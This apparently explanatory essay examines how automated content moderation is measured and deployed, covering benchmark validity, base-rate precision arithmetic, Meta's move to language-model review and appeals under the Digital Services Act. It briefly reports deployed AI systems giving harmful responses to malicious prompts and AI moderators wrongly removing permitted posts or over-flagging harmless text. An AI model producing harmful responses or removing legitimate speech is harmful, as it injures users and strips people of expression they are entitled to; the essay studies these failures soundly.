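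In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes ran the same content through seven moderation systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation classifier and GPT-4o. They found that whether a post was judged to be hate speech depended heavily on the system.

Systems can agree with each other and still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach warn that two models for predicting reoffending may agree closely because both count arrests as crimes. Two moderation benchmarks that both leave out context could likewise share a mistake.

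### Evidence from outside the benchmark

Most of the formats in earlier sections have passed some test of agreement with people, but fewer have been tested on whether they predict anything that happens outside the benchmark.

| Format | What researchers compared it with | A possible outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Graded labels, such as StrongREJECT and FlexGuard | Human ratings or labels | Do people leave a thread more often after comments with higher scores? |
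| Items with context, such as CASE-Bench | The majority of about 21 people | Do the contexts that people accept lead to fewer complaints in use? |
| Free-form explanations, such as HumorBench | Rubrics and human grading | Do moderators who read the explanations make fewer decisions that they later reverse? |

The first outside test would suit Perspective especially well, because Perspective defines a toxic comment partly as one likely to make people leave a discussion. A forum could check this against its records of who stopped posting and when, but it would have to compare similar threads, since people also leave when they get bored.

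How the answers are produced also needs checking, because a graded score may reflect confidence that the content is harmful instead of how severe the harm is, and a written context may give away the label. Scores for free-form answers also depend on the judge. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's measurement framework to LLM judges.

A more direct test of yes/no labels on prompts is whether prompts labelled harmful lead to harmful responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) used 42,000 responses from seven models, which would be 6,000 prompts if each model answered each prompt once. The dataset labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 prompts got a harmful response from any model. Even if all 509 had been labelled malicious, about 84% of the prompts with that label got no harmful response.

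The outcome also depended on the model. Of the 509 prompts, 159 got a harmful response from just one model and only 18 from all seven. Another 43 got harmful responses from all three of Google's Gemma models and none of the others. A developer therefore can't use the prompt labels to predict which prompts their own chatbot will mishandle. The labels can still be correct, since a request for help with a crime is malicious even if the chatbot refuses.

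Majumdar and colleagues labelled Bluesky posts themselves, and judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. Their labels therefore broadly match the platform's moderation decisions. However, both sets of judgements follow the same rules, so the researchers and the platform could miss the same sneer.

*RealHarm* (2025) gets closer to actual harm. It collects documented failures of deployed AI systems and runs ten moderation systems on the conversations to see how many incidents they would have prevented. The failures predate the benchmark, so the researchers couldn't have shaped them to suit a classifier. The count may be too high, because the researchers treated a conversation as caught if a system flagged any message in it, even one that wasn't the problem. The collection also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded,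 which probably favours spectacular failures over less visible harms, such as a family no longer reading the local news site.

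## What happens when these formats are used on real platforms?

On a large platform, several judges may assess the same post, each with different information and different allowed answers. Platforms have often refused to explain how they automate this work, or have made misleading statements about it, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. The general sequence is familiar, though, and a simplified version shows where a judgement can go wrong.

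### From a post to an appeal

Suppose "Lovely neighbours, as always" appears under the noise complaint on a social network that bans demeaning people for their origin.

1. A small, fast classifier scores every new comment from 0 to 1. The network removes anything above 0.95 immediately and sends anything from 0.6 to 0.95 for review. The sneer contains no hostile word, so it scores 0.1 and stays up.
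2. A reader reports the comment, which sends it for review despite its low score. A language model or a human reviewer decides whether it breaks the policy.
3. The network acts on the decision by removing the comment, showing it to fewer people or leaving it alone.
4. If the network removes the comment, the commenter can appeal, and another reviewer decides whether to restore it.

The first step turns the graded score into a yes/no action. A comment that scores 0.94 waits for review and one that scores 0.96 is removed, although the classifier rates them almost the same. If the queue gets too long, the network might raise the lower threshold from 0.6 to 0.7. Comments scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 would then no longer be reviewed, even though the policy hadn't changed.

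The network can lose context at every step. The classifier may receive only the comment, and the reviewer may see the comment and the report but not the story. After a removal, the network might store only the comment and the label "hateful". If it later trains a classifier on those records, that classifier could learn to remove the same comment under the bakery story.

Parts of this sequence are much older than today's chatbots. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) mentions spam filters, keyword lists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Platforms have used machine-learning classifiers since around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it was using language models to give a second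 opinion on some content.

### Labels and reduced reach

Besides removing a post or leaving it untouched, a platform can add a warning or a correction, hide the post behind a click, stop it from earning money, or show it to fewer people. These measures preserve some of the uncertainty in a graded score. For example, a comment that might be a sneer could stay visible to people who open the thread but not be recommended to anyone.

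Each measure still needs its own threshold, and two that look alike can have very different effects. Under Meta's professional fact-checking programme, a "false" rating could reduce a post's reach and prevent it from running as an ad. Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections, has neither effect, according to The Decoder's report on an opinion by the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Many notes also never appear. On X, 87.7% of the notes users proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 were still waiting for more ratings.

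Reduced reach is harder to notice than removal, so a user might assume that nobody found the post interesting and never appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses this by requiring platforms to give users reasons for demoting a post, as well as for removing it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares its results on these posts with its results on a balanced benchmark, assuming the same error rates.

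| | Platform | Balanced benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless items | 999,000 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 4,500 |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | 50 |
| Precision | 8% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

The classifier's AUROC would be the same in both columns, but the platform has 999 harmless posts for every harmful one, so precision there is only 900 / (900 + 9,990), or about 8%.

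This is the main reason for a second stage. If reviewers also catch 90% of the harmful posts they see and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones, the network removes 810 harmful posts and about 100 harmless ones. Precision rises to 89%, while recall falls to 81%. But the harmless posts in the queue were already misclassified once, so they are probably harder than average to judge. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of them, precision would be only 62%.

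The second stage also takes a lot of work. At 30 seconds per post, checking all 10,890 flags would take one person about 91 hours. A language model could do it far faster, which explains much of its appeal to platforms.

Real prevalence can be close to the 0.1% in the example. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity, and 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content. These are percentages of views, not of posts.

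The same report gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures describe Meta's final actions, so they aren't comparable with the 8% for a single classifier's flags. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people relabel a sample of the content Meta acted on. Two people may check the same item, with a third settling any disagreement.

This sample can't show how many harmful posts Meta missed, because it contains only content that Meta acted on. A platform could raise its precision by removing only the most blatant violations. If the people who relabel a comment don't see the story above it, they may repeat the original mistake and count the removal as correct.

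How serious moderation errors look depends on whether we count them as a share of removals or of all content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that Meta mistakenly removed less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content. Both can be true, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. Even the lower rate can mean many mistakes, because people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter. For every 100 billion, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million mistaken removals.

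### Meta's move to AI review

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies that supply reviewers. The new tools are built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

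Meta also published early test results, in which one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it has consistently done better than existing methods.

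Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cited an Axios report that Meta said AI was already doing half of its content review by the summer. That title applies the 90% figure to staff, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, applies it to human review requests for some types of content. These are different claims, because Meta could automate 90% of the requests in a few categories and still keep most of its reviewers.

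*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises complaints from Meta employees that the *Guardian* published on 25 November. The employees, one of whom called the situation "really a mess", alleged that AI systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

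Meta replied that in its latest tests, AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It said users could still appeal.

In September, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) reported a similar concern from the trainer, who considers human reviewers essential. This is an informed opinion, but it doesn't measure how often the new systems fail.

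| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Meta is moving review work from outside companies to AI | Documented in Meta's announcement |
| Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026 | Reported by the press, for the whole company |
| AI makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations | Meta's own average, with no breakdown in its statement |
| Some moderation teams have lost a third to half of their staff | Alleged by employees |
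| AI often removes posts wrongly because it misses nuance | Alleged by employees, without an error rate |

The figure for job cuts comes from The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). It doesn't show how many moderators left.

Meta's average and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. Suppose that, in a test, human reviewers make 80 mistakes on routine posts and 20 on posts that depend on sarcasm or local slang. If the AI makes 57 and 30 on the same posts, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the difficult ones. Employees who handle difficult cases would see the system getting worse. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) criticises accuracy figures for hiding the difference between easy and hard cases. Meta could test the employees' claim by publishing separate results for sarcasm, quotation and each language.

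### Do language models read context better?

One argument for language models is that they can be given the story, the thread and, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy, whereas some classifiers score only a comment's words.

Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* summarises a discussion about automated moderation. Participants said that older tools did fairly well when a post could be judged from its content alone, as with nudity, and much worse when the judgement depended on outside facts. They added that language models had become good enough to help with appeals and with explaining decisions to users.

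Experiments support part of this case. GPT-4 made far fewer errors on counterspeech when its prompt explained the difference between use and mention, and the models tested on CASE-Bench clearly used the contexts they received. Meta's examples also involve combining clues. One system identified a fake sports shop from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Another detected an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which could be innocent on its own.

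But those examples are about fraud, where investigators can often establish what happened. A model's ability to recognise a fake shop is only weak evidence that it can recognise a sneer at immigrants. More context also doesn't guarantee a better reading. When Yue gave Claude Haiku the parent comment, its tendency to treat "you" as toxic became stronger.

Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Meta may also have changed how it measures prevalence during that time, which would make the drop weaker evidence that the models work outside benchmarks. In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said the next reports would reflect the use of AI in measuring prevalence. The same report attributes an earlier apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better reviewer training,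 which changed how people labelled the samples. Meta could separate the two effects by measuring the same posts with both the old and the new method.

Language models therefore have an advantage over filters that see only a comment's words, if the platform gives them the relevant context. There is good public evidence of this for explicit quotation and fraud, but little for local sarcasm and coded threats.

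### What outside groups want

The Oversight Board welcomed Meta's plans with reservations. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) saw potential for fewer wrongful removals and better explanations, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results so outsiders could see how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

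The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, opened a public consultation for guidance aimed at the whole industry. The Board asked for comments on six subjects:

- how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers
- when a system should pass a case to a person
- how to use context without introducing bias or invented facts
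- performance on images, video, audio and languages with little training data
- what to tell users, and how to handle appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, which should help it answer the first question. But the access is confidential, so readers may not be able to check all the evidence behind its conclusions.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism and is one of Meta's "trusted partners", responded with examples of hate that looks harmless out of context. In one, an AI-generated video shows Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the caption "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The caption looks harmless by itself, so a model that can also interpret the video is much more likely than a text-only filter to recognise that the post celebrates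 mass murder.

CyberWell also wants platforms to check usernames and audio as well as posts, and to apply the same rules to accounts with large followings. It worries that people use jokes and disclaimers to get hateful messages past moderators.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries more about wrongful removals. In the first part of their article, York and McSherry accept that automation will stay and could spare moderators from traumatic material, but they note that the people who label training data have to look at it too. In the second part, EFF makes eight recommendations, including that automation should help human moderators without replacing them, that companies should audit it for bias, and that legislators should not require platforms to use it. EFF also recommends that users be able to explain the context of a removed post and that a human moderator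 decide every appeal.

In its announcement, Meta commits to having people handle appeals about disabled accounts, but makes no such commitment for appeals about a single comment.

According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". It is unclear what the 77% is a share of. It presumably means that 77% of the deleted Arabic posts were harmless, a precision of 23%, since deleting 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have removed most of the platform's Arabic content. Either way, the figure is from 2020 or earlier and describes older algorithms, so we can't use it to judge how accurate Meta's language models are.

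### Reporting errors under the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year. They must describe their automated tools and the safeguards around them, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". They must also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision.

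Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. This breakdown can reveal problems that an average hides. For example, if 95% of removals are in languages with 93% precision and the other 5% are in languages with 53% precision, overall precision is still 91%. But the requirement doesn't cover Arabic or Kiswahili, two of the languages that concern EFF.

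Article 15 doesn't give a formula for accuracy or error. The classifier in the earlier example labels 99% of the million posts correctly and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, yet 92% of its flags are wrong. A platform could truthfully report any of these figures. Accuracy is the least useful, since a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. To make reports comparable, platforms would have to publish the counts behind their percentages and explain how they decided which labels were correct.

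Platforms already record successful appeals, but these can be a misleading measure of error. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 5% of the others, and reviewers decide every case correctly, then 200 of 650 appeals succeed. Successful appeals are therefore 2% of removals and about 31% of appeals, while the actual error rate is 10%.

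| | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Restored after appeal | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The platform reverses 31% of the appealed decisions and 2% of all its removals, but the true error rate is 10%. If appealing became harder and half as many people appealed, the platform would reverse only 1% of removals even though it made no fewer mistakes. This matters for Meta because its employees allege that users now have more trouble getting decisions corrected.

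Reversals can also have different causes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company restores posts it removed incorrectly and some posts whose circumstances have changed. It finds some of the mistakes itself, without an appeal. A reviewer might also restore "Lovely neighbours, as always" because the commenter has explained that the story was about the family's broken windows. The first reviewer may have applied the policy correctly to the words alone, in which case the mistake was not showing that reviewer the story.

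Appeals by people whose posts the platform removed can't reveal harmful posts that it left up. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by letting people who reported a post complain if the platform takes no action. It also bars platforms from deciding these complaints solely by automated means. But someone has to report the sneer first, and the family may never see it, or may not want to draw more attention to themselves.

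A platform could better estimate the error rate by taking a random sample of both removed posts and posts still online, and having reviewers judge each post with its thread visible. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a simple random sample of 10,000 posts would contain only about ten harmful ones, so the platform would need to sample more heavily from high-scoring posts and correct for this afterwards. It would still have to include some low-scoring posts, because the classifier gave "Lovely neighbours, as always" a low score.
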